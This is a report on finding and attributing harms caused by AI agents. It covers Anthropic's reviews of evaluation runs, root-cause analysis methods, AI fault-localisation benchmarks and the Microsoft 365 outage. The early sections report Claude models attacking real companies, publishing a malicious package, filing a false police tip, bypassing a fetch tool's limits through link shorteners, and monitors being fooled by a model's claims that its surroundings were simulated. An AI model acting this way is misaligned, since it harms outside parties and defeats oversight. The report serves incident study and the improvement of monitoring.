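Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 evaluation runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. The review began on 23 July and by the next day had found three incidents, involving six runs. In each incident, a Claude model had to break into a fictional company's systems to retrieve a hidden piece of data. Its instructions stated that it had no internet access, but it did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and an outside partner.

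In four of the runs, a model attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target, and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another run, a model published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. In the remaining run, a model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped after concluding that the target was real.

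The earliest incident dated from April. By 30 July, Anthropic had reached two of the three victims and neither had noticed anything, so an investigation that depended on a complaint might never have started.

Such a search is difficult because harmful runs are so rare, at six in 141,006, or about one in 23,500. Suppose an automated screen catches all six but also wrongly flags 1% of the harmless runs. It would raise about 1,410 false flags, and only one flag in 236 would be real. At fifteen minutes per flag, one person would need about nine working weeks to check them all. For half of the flags to be real, the screen could wrongly flag only about one harmless run in 23,500.

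A second screen could check what the first one flagged. If it also had a 1% false alarm rate and its errors were independent of the first screen's, only about 14 false flags would remain. But both screens would use the same transcripts, and a harmless run that triggers one will often trigger the other, so the real improvement would be smaller.

When harm is common, false flags make up a smaller share of all flags. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested Claude Mythos 5 with internet access deliberately switched on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the scope of the test in 9 of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. In those 43 runs, the same screen would be expected to raise less than one false flag along with the nine true ones, so it makes sense to search the riskiest runs first.

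But a narrow search can miss incidents in records it doesn't cover. In July, Anthropic used an AI agent to choose which runs to examine, to save time, and the agent missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Staff found the set in August while preparing material for an outside review by METR. It contained a fourth incident, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into other organisations' systems. The total rose to seven runs. The July search missed this incident because it never examined the transcript, not because of its false alarm rate.

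Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, according to an assessment it published on 9 September. A first scan looked for simple signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, and selected 9.2 million transcripts for Claude to review. A 1% false alarm rate in Claude's review would have produced about 92,000 false flags, so even a two-stage search on this scale needs a very precise reviewer.

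The wide scan found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity. This is only moderately reassuring, because a scan that catches half of such incidents would still find all four about one time in sixteen, and Anthropic knew about these four when it designed the scan. An unfamiliar kind of incident would have been easier to miss.

The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* notes that hardly any other developer could search on this scale, and that legal duties to report an incident begin only once a company knows of it. Before July, Anthropic had mostly searched much less. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it admits that its monitoring had missed evaluations, especially those run by outside partners, and that it generally reviewed only a sample of those transcripts afterwards. A random 10% sample of the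 141,006 runs would have included, on average, fewer than one of the six harmful runs.

### A false tip to the police

On 9 October Anthropic reported smaller incidents, which *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts into four kinds: running commands on a server through a software flaw, submitting sensitive forms on real websites, bypassing a restriction to reach data, and evading the limits of a tool for fetching web pages. Some involved US government websites. Anthropic judged that the incidents had "minimal real-world impact".

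In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. It used the police form on a page about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia to report that it had seen someone who matched the description, but the page contained no description. Anthropic had told the model not to log in, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but the instructions "did not rule out form submissions", according to a passage quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026).

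The model sent the tip on 18 July. Anthropic found it 72 days later, on 28 September, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Cuts Live Internet Access for Internal AI Tests* (2026). Both that article and CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026) report that Anthropic notified the police on 7 October. The police called the delay unacceptable.

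Anthropic had been reviewing transcripts for most of those 72 days. The July search covered cybersecurity evaluations, but this was an ordinary browsing task. The September scan was much wider, but its reported result covered incidents at least as severe as the break-ins, and a false tip would probably not have qualified. Filling in a form is also normal for a browsing agent, so to recognise this case a reviewer had to notice that the form was real, that it belonged to the police and that the statement was invented.

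Two models evaded the fetching tool's limits by using link-shortening services, which turn a long web address into a short one that redirects to it. If the operator's log stores only the address the agent requested, it will contain the shortener's address and not that of the site the agent reached. An investigator who searched that log for visits to the site would find none, even though the site's own log would include the visit.

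After these findings, Anthropic switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations. Bot Mutiny quotes the company as saying that access will stay off until it confirms that its monitoring can "reliably catch behaviors like these".

### After the action leaves the agent's view

A transcript contains what the agent sent and what it received in response. The false tip described in Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) could have started a useless line of inquiry in a murder case. The transcript could not show whether it did, because that depended on what happened inside the police's systems. The police learned of the tip only when Anthropic told them. Fortune reports that they then found it in the website's records and confirmed that it had been treated as spam and never forwarded to them.

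The malicious package had effects in more places. The agent that published it ended up harming a security company it didn't know existed. The company's scanner installed the package automatically, and the hidden code sent the company's credentials to a collection point that the agent had set up, so this victim became visible from the agent's side. A machine that ran the code but couldn't send anything out might not have appeared there, and somebody would have to examine that machine to find out what the package did on it.

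Anthropic also expanded its account of the attack on the similarly named company. The July report describes stolen credentials and access to a database, and the September assessment adds that the model downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. The damage from deleted records can surface much later, when a service needs them, and by then an engineer at that company would have little reason to suspect another company's AI test.

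Transcripts can also mislead human and automated reviewers. Anthropic tested whether its newer monitors, which examine an agent's written reasoning, would have caught the incidents. They would have missed the malicious package because they accepted the model's repeated statements that its surroundings were simulated. When Anthropic showed fresh copies of the same model the tool call results one at a time, without the earlier reasoning, the copies were much more likely to conclude that the systems were real. This suggests that monitors should judge an agent's actions and the results it received separately from its written reasoning about them.

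In all of these incidents, a careful reader could tell from the transcript that the actions were wrong. That reader would not find a problem with the shop's retry change, because its transcript contains a reasonable request, an edit to one number and passing tests, and ends twelve days before the database slowed.

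## How do engineers locate the source of a failure, and how often are they right?

Because the agent's transcript looks fine, an investigator at the shop has to start from the slow payments and work backwards. Engineers use the terms "fault localisation" and "root cause analysis" for this search for the component where a failure began. *Anomaly Detection and Root Cause Analysis for Microservice Systems* (2026) cites reports that the search can take several hours or more without an automated tool.

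### Checking recent changes

Engineers often begin by listing the releases and configuration changes made shortly before the trouble started. They undo the one most likely to have caused it and check whether the service recovers. This can restore the service before anyone understands why it failed.

The method assumes that a change set off the failure, that somebody logged that change, and that the effect followed soon after. The shop's investigators would have to go back through several hundred changes to reach the one the agent made.

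If a system recovers after an engineer reverses a change, that is also weaker evidence than it seems that the change caused the failure. Suppose an engineer reverses that afternoon's release at 9:00 p.m. and payments speed up at 9:15. Payments may have sped up because fewer people were shopping by then. To find out, the engineer would have to restore the release under the same load, or compare servers that have it with servers that don't.

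### Following the dependency graph

Operators can use their traces to draw a dependency graph, which shows which services call which. The engineer starts at the service where customers noticed the problem, looks at the services it calls, and moves to whichever one is behaving abnormally. The search ends at an abnormal component whose dependencies are all normal.

On the slow evening, this correctly leads from checkout to payments to the database. But it misses inventory, which sent the retries, because payments never calls inventory. To find the retries, the engineer has to look at everything else that uses the database.

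The method also assumes that a faulty service looks faulty. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (Bi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test case in which a wrong setting left an inventory service with no running copies behind it, so the cart service's calls to it were refused. Inventory reported no errors because its requests had dropped from about 1,450 a minute to none. An automated tool called mABC followed the failing calls down the chain and stopped at cart, where the errors were. The evidence pointing to inventory was in cart's own log, where a line about refused connections to inventory appeared 43 times before the fault and 609 times during it.

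Researchers have built many neural networks that use the dependency graph, but it's unclear how much the graph helps. *Does Graph Structure Earn Its Place in Microservice Root-Cause Analysis?* (Buljić, 2026) compared models that were identical except for one term that passes information between neighbouring services. On RCAEval, a public collection of test faults, the model with this term scored 0.003 higher than the one without it on a scale from 0 to 1, a difference well within chance.

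### Learning a causal graph from measurements

A call graph leaves out some of the ways services affect each other. Researchers have therefore tried to learn a causal graph from metrics, which are regular measurements such as response time and processor use. Each node is one metric, and an arrow means that one metric affects another. Pham, Ha and Zhang (2024), in *Root Cause Analysis for Microservices based on Causal Inference*, point out that such a graph can connect services that never communicate but share a machine. The shop needs a graph like this for its shared database.

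The best-known method, the PC algorithm, starts with a link between every pair of metrics and removes links that the data don't support. Suppose database latency (the time the database takes to answer) affects inventory latency, which affects payments latency. All three rise and fall together. But among requests with the same inventory latency, database latency gives no further information about payments latency, so the algorithm removes the link between database and payments latency. A second program then ranks the possible causes, for example by moving at random along the remaining links and counting how often it lands on each metric.

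The data often don't determine which way the arrows point. The same pattern would appear if payments affected inventory and inventory affected the database, or if inventory affected both payments and the database. The PC algorithm also assumes that no unmeasured factor affects two metrics at once. A busy evening increases the load on every service, so if no metric tracks the number of shoppers, the algorithm may link two services that don't affect each other.

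Pham and colleagues tested nine methods for learning a causal graph and 21 for finding a root cause. All the common graph-learning methods had difficulty with large graphs and with determining which way the arrows should point. No root-cause method did well in every situation, and results on computer-generated data poorly predicted results on running test applications.

Bi and colleagues report worse results. On 90 test faults, a method called RCD, which learns its graph from metrics, ranked a true cause first in 5.9% of cases, compared with 5.5% for a random ranking. CIRCA, which builds its graph from the call graph and operators' knowledge, did so in 17.8%. The best of these older methods, NSigma, was right in 38.9% of cases and uses no graph. It compares each metric before and during the incident and ranks the largest rises first. These methods differ in more than their graphs, but this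 evidence gives an operator little reason to choose a learned graph.

### Asking which component departed from normal

A service can be slow because something is wrong with it or because it is waiting for another service. *Causal structure-based root cause analysis of outliers* (Budhathoki, Minorics and colleagues, 2022) separates the two with a structural causal model, which uses an equation to relate each component to whatever directly affects it.

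Consider a simpler system than the shop's, in which payments waits for inventory and inventory waits for the database:

- Payments latency = 100 ms + inventory latency
- Inventory latency = 50 ms + database latency

The database normally takes 50 ms, so inventory takes 100 ms and payments 200 ms. During an incident, the database takes 650 ms and payments 800 ms. To find each service's own time, the engineer subtracts the time it spent waiting:

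| Service | Normal latency | Latency in the incident | Own time, normally | Own time in the incident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payments | 200 ms | 800 ms | 100 ms | 100 ms |
| Inventory | 100 ms | 700 ms | 50 ms | 50 ms |
| Database | 50 ms | 650 ms | 50 ms | 650 ms |

All three latencies rose by 600 ms, so the size of the rise doesn't distinguish them. But payments and inventory each added exactly their usual delay, and only the database behaved abnormally.

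In real systems each service's own time varies, so the full method works with probabilities:

1. Engineers use data from ordinary days to estimate the equations and how much each service's own time varies.
2. They calculate each service's own time during the incident, as in the table.
3. They score how unusual the payments latency was. The score is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability of a latency at least that high on an ordinary day. If one request in 10,000 takes 800 ms or more, the score is 9.2.
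4. They replace one service's own time with random values from ordinary days, leave the others as they were in the incident, and calculate how much less likely such a high latency becomes. This is another counterfactual test.
5. The answer can depend on which services they have already replaced, so they average over every possible order. These averages are called Shapley values, and they add up to the score.

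In the three-service example, the own times of payments and inventory never vary, so replacing them changes nothing, and the database gets the whole 9.2. Blame can also be shared. In Budhathoki and colleagues' invented example of a slow request to a retail website, the web service gets 58% of the blame and the database 40%.

The component that looks most unusual may not be the source of the failure. *Causal structure based root cause analysis of outliers* (Janzing, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which a cause is two standard deviations above its average, which is rare, and its effect adds an ordinary variation of its own. The effect ends up about 2.1 standard deviations above average, so it looks more unusual than its cause even though it responded normally.

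The method needs a correct causal graph without loops, equations for every component, and a way to recover each component's own contribution from the measurements. Budhathoki and colleagues tested it on 1,000 randomly generated graphs, where it ranked causes better than a simple comparison of how unusual each value was. When they removed up to 40% of the arrows from the graphs, the method did worse, but no worse than the simple comparison. These simulations used only linear equations, and the paper's one real case concerns floods on English rivers, so the paper offers little direct evidence about computer systems.

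In *Root Cause Analysis of Outliers with Missing Structural Knowledge*, Okati, Garrido Mejia and colleagues (2024) object that the method relies on the equations where there is least data to estimate them. For example, an equation learned while the database took about 50 ms may be badly wrong at 650 ms. In a later version of the paper, Orchard, Okati and colleagues (2025) add that engineers often have only one or a few measurements from after a fault, too few for most methods.

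The method would also have difficulty with the shop's retry limit. The limit affects how many extra queries a slow database causes, so it belongs to the link between two components. *Root Cause Explanation of Outliers under Noisy Mechanisms* (2023) criticises the 2022 method for assuming that faults don't start in such links, and extends it to cover faults that do.

Retries also create a loop, because a slow database causes retries and retries slow the database. *Root Cause Analysis of Outliers in Unknown Cyclic Graphs* (Schkoda and Janzing, 2026) shows that even with loops, one can narrow the search to a short list containing the true cause and any of its direct causes that lie on a loop with it. An engineer at the shop might therefore be left with both the database and the retries, unable to tell from the measurements which was the source.

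The choice of "ordinary days" may matter even more. Budhathoki and colleagues consider a rare event that needs several independent conditions at once. Each condition's share of the blame is −ln *p*, where *p* is how often it normally holds. Suppose an agent changed the retry limit to five, and payments slow down only when the limit is five and the evening is very busy. One evening in ten is that busy. If engineers take the past ten days as normal, and the limit was five on all of them, then *p* for the limit is 1, so the agent's change gets no blame and the busy evening gets all of it. If they use data from before the change, when the limit was never five, *p* is 0 and the formula gives no finite answer.

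### From a component to an actor

In the three-service example, the engineer learns that the database was slow but not why. A crowd of shoppers, the nightly report, a coding agent's retries or a failing disk could all produce the same 650 ms. The calculation stops at the database because the model includes nothing that affects the database.

The engineer can add more variables, such as the number of queries from each service, and might trace the load to the inventory service's retries and then to the retry limit. But no analysis of the measurements from the slow evening can show whether the agent or a person changed the limit, because the measurements would be the same either way. To find out, the engineer needs the records that connect the edit to a particular run.

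To attribute a failure to an agent, engineers have to identify both the right component and the right run. Suppose they name the right component in 80% of incidents, and can then use their records to find the right run in 90% of cases. If the errors are independent, they will get both right only 72% of the time.

Published accuracy figures cover only the first finding. In Bi and colleagues' 90 cases, the correct answer is a service in 59, a pod (one running copy of a service) in 20 and a machine in 11, but never a person or an agent. Other researchers test whether one can tell which agent in a team made a decisive mistake, but they work mainly from the agents' transcripts.

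### How well AI systems locate faults

Researchers now also give fault localisation to AI agents, which query the telemetry and then name a cause. In *Cloud-OpsBench*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested eleven models on 754 faults of 57 types. They injected each fault into a running test application, either OnlineBoutique, an online shop with 11 services, or TrainTicket, a ticketing site with 41. After checking that the fault had caused visible trouble, they saved what twelve diagnostic tools would return, so that every model could investigate the same recorded incident. Each model chose its own queries and had up to 20 steps. Its answer counted as correct only if it named both the faulty component and the type of fault.

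GLM-5.1 had the best joint accuracy on OnlineBoutique, at 0.78, and GPT-5 had the best on TrainTicket, at 0.68. The eleven models averaged 0.59 on OnlineBoutique and 0.49 on TrainTicket. In a later test with up to 50 tool calls, GLM-5.1 running inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, reached 0.86 and 0.67. Stronger models have since appeared.

Agents did much worse on the faults most like the shop's. TrainTicket's hardest cases are slowdowns from overloaded processors or poor network connections, in which every service can look healthy. The best model solved 29% of these cases. GPT-5 solved none, although it solved 88% of the easy cases on the same site. When TrainTicket's shared database failed, agents sometimes blamed the services that had reported the errors.

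GPT-5 also often named the right cause without the evidence to confirm it. It did this in 33.1% of all cases on OnlineBoutique and 29.4% on TrainTicket, or between 40% and 50% of its correct answers. Wang and colleagues read 100 such runs by three models. In 73 of them, the agent had stopped at a revealing log line or event without tracing it to its source, and in 22 it had guessed from ambiguous evidence. In the other five, it had found a valid route that the researchers hadn't listed.

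In one run, an agent saw a service's latency rise from about 2 ms to 4 seconds and reported an artificial delay in the code. The code did contain a three-second pause, but the agent never opened it. Guessing is easier in a test, where agents receive a list of the possible components and fault types. A diagnosis like this would be hard to defend in a real dispute over who caused an outage, even if it was right.

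*Beyond Fault Localization* (Lu, Fang and colleagues, August 2026) compared nine agent frameworks, the programs that give a model instructions for investigating and run its queries. With the same Qwen model in all nine, accuracy on 500 faults ranged from 42.6% to 79.6%. The three best frameworks were all general-purpose, and the five designed for fault localisation came last. Switching one framework to a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, raised its accuracy from 79.2% to 90.0%.

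The weaker model was much less accurate when the fault was further from the symptom. With Qwen, Claude Code was right in 89.5% of cases when the fault was two steps from the service that raised the alarm, and in 57.1% when it was five steps away. Sonnet's accuracy in the framework it ran in barely declined over the same range, from 88.2% to 85.7%. A stronger model may therefore help most with indirect harms, though the study contains few cases with faults that far away.

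Lu and colleagues also checked whether the agents could reconstruct the path from the fault to the symptom. They scored the links each agent proposed from 0 to 1, with both missed and false links lowering the score. Even in runs that named the right source, no framework averaged more than 0.67. They also read 154 failed runs closely. In about 64% of these, the agent had claimed that one service affected another without testing that link. In about 36%, it had relied on the strongest signal, which can lead an agent to blame a service harmed by the fault, such as payments at the shop, when the source shows weaker symptoms.

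In October, Bi and colleagues reported a similar advantage for simple set-ups, using 90 cases from eight public datasets. They compared five published agents, whose programs prescribe part of the investigation, with three simple set-ups that leave the investigation to the model: a single call with a package of evidence, an agent that writes database queries, and Codex. Averaged over three mid-priced models, the simple set-ups ranked a true cause first in 65–77% of cases, compared with 16–53% for the published agents.

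When calls to inventory were refused, one published agent wrongly blamed cart because it followed a fixed procedure that never read logs, so it missed the line that named inventory. All three simple set-ups found the right answer. This suggests that fixed procedures cause the published agents' lower accuracy, but Bi and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't shown this, since they didn't remove the procedures from an agent and test it again.

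The best run, with GPT-6.1 Sol in Codex, was right in 88.9% of cases. Each case cost about 26 cents and took under five minutes. Weaker models were less consistent. Three runs of GPT-6 Luna in Codex on the same cases scored 62%, 69% and 76%. An operator using a model like that should run it several times and treat disagreement between the runs as a sign that the answer may be wrong.

None of these studies reports how human engineers would do on the same cases, so they don't show whether an operator would gain accuracy or only speed by switching to an AI system.

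### Do injected faults resemble real ones?

Almost all of this evidence comes from faults that researchers caused on purpose. The researchers therefore know the right answer, which is often unknown in real incidents, but this method also affects which faults they can study.

In *A Multi-Dataset Benchmark for Evaluating LLM Agents in Microservice Failure Diagnosis*, Cai, Nie and colleagues (2026) explain that many injected faults never become test cases. Retries or automatic scaling hide some faults. Others set off an alarm but leave too little telemetry for even an expert to reconstruct what happened, or do something other than what the researchers intended. The researchers kept only cases that an expert could trace from beginning to end. This is sensible for a test with an answer key, but it excludes the incidents that are hardest to attribute.

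Bi and colleagues similarly excluded cases with several faults, cases with no visible evidence and cases where the period before the fault wasn't clean. Those rules would exclude the evening when the shop's retries and nightly report together overloaded the database. Cloud-OpsBench leaves out faults that engineers can diagnose only with long historical records, so it would probably also exclude a fault caused by a change made twelve days earlier.

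Cai and colleagues acknowledge that injected faults have one cause and controlled settings, whereas production failures often have several causes at once, come and go, or build up over a long time. Their test applications have around a dozen services, while production systems can have thousands.

The mix of faults differs too. In the larger of their two datasets, 39 of 400 cases (about 10%) involve a bad release or a misconfiguration. In Google's postmortems, releases and configuration changes made up 68% of triggers. Triggers aren't quite comparable with injected faults, but the gap is large enough that the dataset probably under-represents faults caused by someone's change, which matter most for attributing harm to an agent.

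Some benchmarks also reward guessing. Buljić found that a score based only on which system was involved, with no telemetry from the incident, reached 0.488 on RCAEval. One likely reason is that researchers tend to inject faults into the same few services. Pham and colleagues, for instance, used a version of TrainTicket with 64 services but injected faults into only five.

A more basic limitation is that every case in these tests has a component at fault, and the AI system has to name one. The tests therefore can't measure how often it would blame a component, such as an agent, for a slowdown that was only a coincidence of heavy traffic and bad timing.

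For these reasons, an operator should expect lower accuracy on a real incident like the shop's than the published scores suggest. None of Cloud-OpsBench's twelve tools returns a history of changes, so the benchmark doesn't test looking at what changed recently, which is often the first thing engineers check. An operator could partly fill this gap by running drills on a copy of its own system. One team would have an agent submit a harmful change among many ordinary ones and wait until the next load test. Another team would then name the component and the run that changed it. In some drills, the right answer would be that no agent was involved.

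## Why do some harms appear weeks later, or only under load?

The agent's retry change caused no visible harm for twelve days, and a drill that ended before the next heavy load would have missed the problem. Some of the mechanisms that cause such delays also keep a failure going after its trigger has ended.

### Defects that wait for a trigger

In 1990 the psychologist James Reason explained industrial accidents partly by latent failures, which go unnoticed in a system until something triggers them. How long a latent failure stays hidden depends on how rare its trigger is. If payments slow only on very busy evenings, and one evening in ten is that busy, there is a 28% chance that twelve evenings in a row pass without harm, so the shop's delay was not unusual.

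The wait gets much longer when the harm needs two conditions at once. Suppose the nightly report must also run late, which happens on one evening in ten regardless of traffic. Both conditions then hold on one evening in a hundred, so the defect has a 74% chance of staying hidden for 30 days and a 30% chance for 120 days. Real conditions often occur together, which shortens the wait. For example, a busy evening may delay the report. But a long quiet period after an agent's change is weak evidence that the change was harmless.

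### Failures that only some observers see

A harm can also start immediately but go unnoticed. In 2017 Peng Huang and colleagues described gray failure, in which a component partly fails and only some observers notice. muratbuffalo's *Paper review. Gray Failure* (2019) lists forms such as slow responses, random loss of network packets, unreliable disk access and memory leaks. In an example from The Paper Trail's *Gray Failures* (2020), a service passes automatic health checks inside its data centre, while users outside have been unable to get through an overwhelmed firewall for an hour.

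Hardware can fail this way too. *Fail-slow at Scale* (2018) draws on 101 reports by engineers and operators about machines that kept working, but far below their normal speed. In one case, processors ran at half speed because they weren't getting enough power.

The shop could easily have a gray failure too. Its monitoring might check only whether the inventory program is running and get a response in five milliseconds, while a real stock check waits several seconds for the database. If the agent used that health check to confirm that its change was safe, its transcript would accurately record a healthy result despite the slow stock checks.

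Gray failure also obscures when a harm began. If payments slow on Monday but the first alarm comes on Thursday, a change made on Wednesday looks like a likely cause, even though the harm had already begun. Investigators should therefore use customers' own requests to date the start of the harm wherever possible, and treat the first alarm only as the latest time it could have started.

### Retries that multiply

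A retry limit has almost no effect until calls begin to fail. The table shows the average number of calls the shop's inventory client makes for each stock check, assuming every attempt is equally likely to fail.

| Chance that an attempt fails | Limit of two retries | Limit of five retries |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.01 | 1.01 |
| 50% | 1.75 | 1.97 |
| 90% | 2.71 | 4.69 |
| 100% | 3 | 6 |

At a 1% failure rate, the agent's change adds about one call per million stock checks, too few to notice. When every call fails, it doubles the load on a database that is already in trouble. No number of tests on a healthy system can reveal that doubling.

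Retries in several layers multiply. If the website tries checkout up to four times, checkout tries inventory four times on each of those attempts, and inventory does the same with the database, a single click can produce 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 database queries. Layers like these are common. ACM Queue gives the example of a file system that depends on a coordination service, which in turn depends on the system that looks up network addresses. Each has its own timeouts and retries, and together they can cause cascading delays and failures.

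This makes it hard to predict an edit's effect from the edit alone. With three attempts in each of three layers, one click can cause at most 27 queries. Raising one layer to six attempts, as the shop's agent did, doubles that maximum to 54. The agent's transcript and the code review both show a 2 replaced by a 5. The agent or the reviewer would have had to know the limits in the other two layers, which may well belong to other teams, to foresee the 27 additional queries.

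### Failures that outlast their trigger

Some overloads continue after their trigger has gone. Bronson, Charapko and colleagues named these metastable failures in *Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* (2021). Drawing on a decade of experience with very large systems, they report that such failures have caused outages lasting from minutes to hours and can happen without any software bug, hardware fault or configuration error. The root cause is often a feature meant to make the system faster or more reliable.

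Retries are a good example. Suppose a server can handle 1,000 requests a second and receives 700. Clients retry once if they get no answer within a second.

1. A network fault loses the server's replies. Every request now fails from the client's point of view, so the clients send each one again, and the load rises to 1,400 a second.
2. The server falls behind by 400 requests every second. After ten seconds at this load, 4,000 requests are waiting, and a new one has to wait about four seconds.
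3. The fault ends and the replies get through, but each arrives about three seconds after the client gave up. The clients still retry everything, so the load stays at 1,400.

The server is now working at full capacity on answers that nobody is waiting for. Because every new request arrives twice, it can catch up only if new requests fall below 500 a second, which brings the total load below 1,000. At 700 new requests a second, the server can be either healthy or stuck, depending on what happened earlier. *Modeling Metastability* (Haeberlen, 2025) distinguishes this from an ordinary overload, in which throughput recovers once the shock has passed.

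The trigger can be very small. If the server briefly ran at half speed, as the processors that were short of power did, its capacity would fall to 500 requests and the usual 700 would overload it. By the time anybody looked, the processor would be back at full speed and would not look like the cause.

A stuck server recovers when new requests fall below its capacity divided by the number of attempts per request. If the shop's database behaved like this server, it would recover below 333 new requests a second under the old limit of two retries, but only below 167 under the agent's limit of five. If traffic fell below 333 at midnight and below 167 at three in the morning, the agent's change would have caused the last three hours of the slowdown, even if something unrelated started it and would have done so under the old limit too. An investigator who asks only what started the slowdown will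 miss that the agent's change prolonged it.

Bronson and colleagues' examples were simplified versions of failures at Facebook, so Huang, Magnusson and colleagues searched public incident reports for more examples, from large and small organisations, in *Metastable Failures in the Wild*. Brooker (2021) thinks Bronson and colleagues' paper overstates its novelty, since people in control engineering, health care and operations research already knew of similar problems. That criticism seems fair, but it only concerns who deserves credit, and Brooker otherwise welcomes the paper.

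An operator may be able to find out in advance whether a change makes a service vulnerable. *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) combines queueing theory, simulation and emulated services to predict the conditions under which a service could get stuck. The paper demonstrates this on one simple example, so it's unclear how well it would work on a system with hundreds of services. Even a rough model would help with attribution, though, because the operator could compare its predictions with and without the agent's change.

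### The Microsoft 365 outage of 12 November 2026

After outages that included Microsoft's, the Homeland Security secretary blamed super intelligence. Microsoft's outage involved a latent defect and a self-sustaining overload. The defect was in a group of gateway servers that handle connections to Microsoft's email service, Exchange Online, and many other Microsoft services.

In July, Microsoft installed a Windows update made specifically for these gateways. Under heavy load, the update could cause lock contention, in which parts of a program delay each other while waiting for the same resource. This could continue until the server ran out of processor time and memory. *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug* (Constantin, 2026) explains that Microsoft had load-tested the update, but mainly on weaker machines with fewer processor cores, where the contention is milder.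 The update ran worldwide for more than three months without trouble.

Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026), the final report of 20 November, lists three conditions that together triggered the defect. Planned maintenance had reduced capacity, Teams traffic had shifted to the Exchange Online gateways, and North American traffic was at its peak. Earlier accounts supply approximate times:

| Condition | When it began |
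|---|---|
| Defect in the gateway software | July, more than three months before |
| Nearly 14% of server capacity out of service | The day before |
| Teams traffic moved to the same gateways | About 15 hours before |
| Peak North American demand | That morning, US time |

With 14% of the servers missing, each of the others carried about 16% more traffic. At 16:20 UTC, servers began to lock up. The service automatically sent their traffic to the remaining healthy servers, which then locked up too. According to Office Watch's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026), more than 80% had stopped responding in under two hours. If demand held steady, the remaining fifth faced about five times their normal share. Redistributing traffic protects users when a single server fails, but here it spread the failure, much as Bronson and colleagues describe. Barriers meant to contain the failure within one region also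 failed.

Recovery was slow partly because waiting traffic overwhelmed servers as soon as they restarted. Microsoft's usual tools also couldn't quickly reverse a change that was several months old, so engineers had to write a new update that restored the earlier code. They began installing it at 07:20 UTC on 13 November, 15 hours into the outage, and brought servers back in batches. 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026* gives 16:10 UTC as the end of the impact, 23 hours and 50 minutes after it began.

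At 07:20 UTC, the middle of the night in North America, the servers still hadn't recovered, although the peak there had passed hours earlier. This suggests a metastable failure but doesn't prove it, because the defect was still in place, customers in Asia were at work and Europe was starting its day.

Some of the harm from the Outlook outage came later or elsewhere. According to Neowin's account of the final report, quoted in Slashdot's *Microsoft Admits Some Emails Bounced During Global Outlook Outage, Reveals New Failures* (2026), some delayed messages expired because they were addressed to consumer mailboxes that had been inactive for more than 30 days. A security feature that removes malicious emails after delivery also ran late. If someone opened such an email during the delay, any damage would trace back to the July update, but their employer would have little reason to look there.

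### Which condition was the cause?

Microsoft states that the three conditions, even in combination, were within normal operating limits and would have caused no disruption without the defect. The defect was therefore a but-for cause of the outage. But it had already been present through dozens of weekday peaks without causing an outage, so the defect and peak demand alone were not enough. If the outage needed all three conditions, as Microsoft's account implies, it had four but-for causes, the defect and three ordinary events.

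Singling out the defect still makes sense as a decision about what to repair, because Microsoft can remove the defect, whereas peak demand returns every weekday. But investigators who took the previous month as normal and searched for departures from it could miss the defect, just as they could miss the shop's retry limit.

The list of causes also changed during the investigation. Kelly (2026), in *Microsoft 365 outage*, quotes a Microsoft executive who attributed the outage to "three main factors", while the final report lists a defect and three conditions. In its preliminary report of 15 November, Microsoft attributed the missing 14% of capacity to an unrelated problem the day before, but in the final report it attributed the reduced capacity to planned maintenance. If an agent had scheduled that maintenance, someone reading only the preliminary report would have had no reason to investigate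 the agent.

### Blaming or clearing an agent

Microsoft ruled out AI as the cause before it published these details. In a statement reproduced in *Microsoft Outage* (Tsai, 2026), the company called the outage "a technical issue not related to cyber or AI / agents" and blamed an earlier network capacity upgrade, whose effects had surfaced after a recent network change. *Microsoft apologises for 24-hour global outage, blames tech glitch* (Gupta, 2026) reported this on 14 November, a day before the preliminary report named the July update.

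The denial may well be correct, but the statement included no evidence for it. Microsoft could check fairly quickly that no agent had been acting on the gateways that day. To rule out any causal role for agents, it would also have to establish that none had written the July update, scheduled the maintenance or moved the Teams traffic. An agent that did any of these things would have been a but-for cause, though not necessarily at fault.

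Someone checking recent changes in reverse order would find the move of Teams traffic long before the July update. An agent that had moved the traffic would have been the obvious suspect, although the move was routine and was dangerous only because of somebody else's defect. An agent that had written the update would have been harder to find, because more than three months of other changes came between the update and the outage. Investigators who start with the latest change will therefore tend to blame agents that operate systems and overlook agents that write code.

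A wrong start time can change which causes seem plausible. Redmond (2026), in *The Great Exchange Online Outage of November 2026*, noticed that one of Microsoft's own records put the start at 10:05 GMT, more than six hours too early. Someone who relied on that record would have ruled out the North American peak as a cause, because it was five in the morning in New York.

Undoing a change is a poor test of whether it caused a failure when the failure can sustain itself. Suppose an agent's release briefly slows the 1,000-request server, and retries then keep it from recovering. An engineer reverses the release and nothing improves, so the agent seems not to be responsible, even though its release triggered the failure. A harmless release can also be blamed by mistake, because reversing a release usually restarts the program, which can empty its queue, and the service may recover because of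 the restart.

A better procedure is to end the overload first, by turning away some traffic or switching off retries. Engineers can then raise the load step by step on two copies of the service, one with the agent's change and one without, and reproduce the suspected trigger on both. If only one copy stays overloaded, or if one needs a much larger drop in traffic to recover, they have measured what the change contributed. The comparison takes time and spare machines, so it has to wait until service is restored for customers.

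### Records that expire before the harm appears

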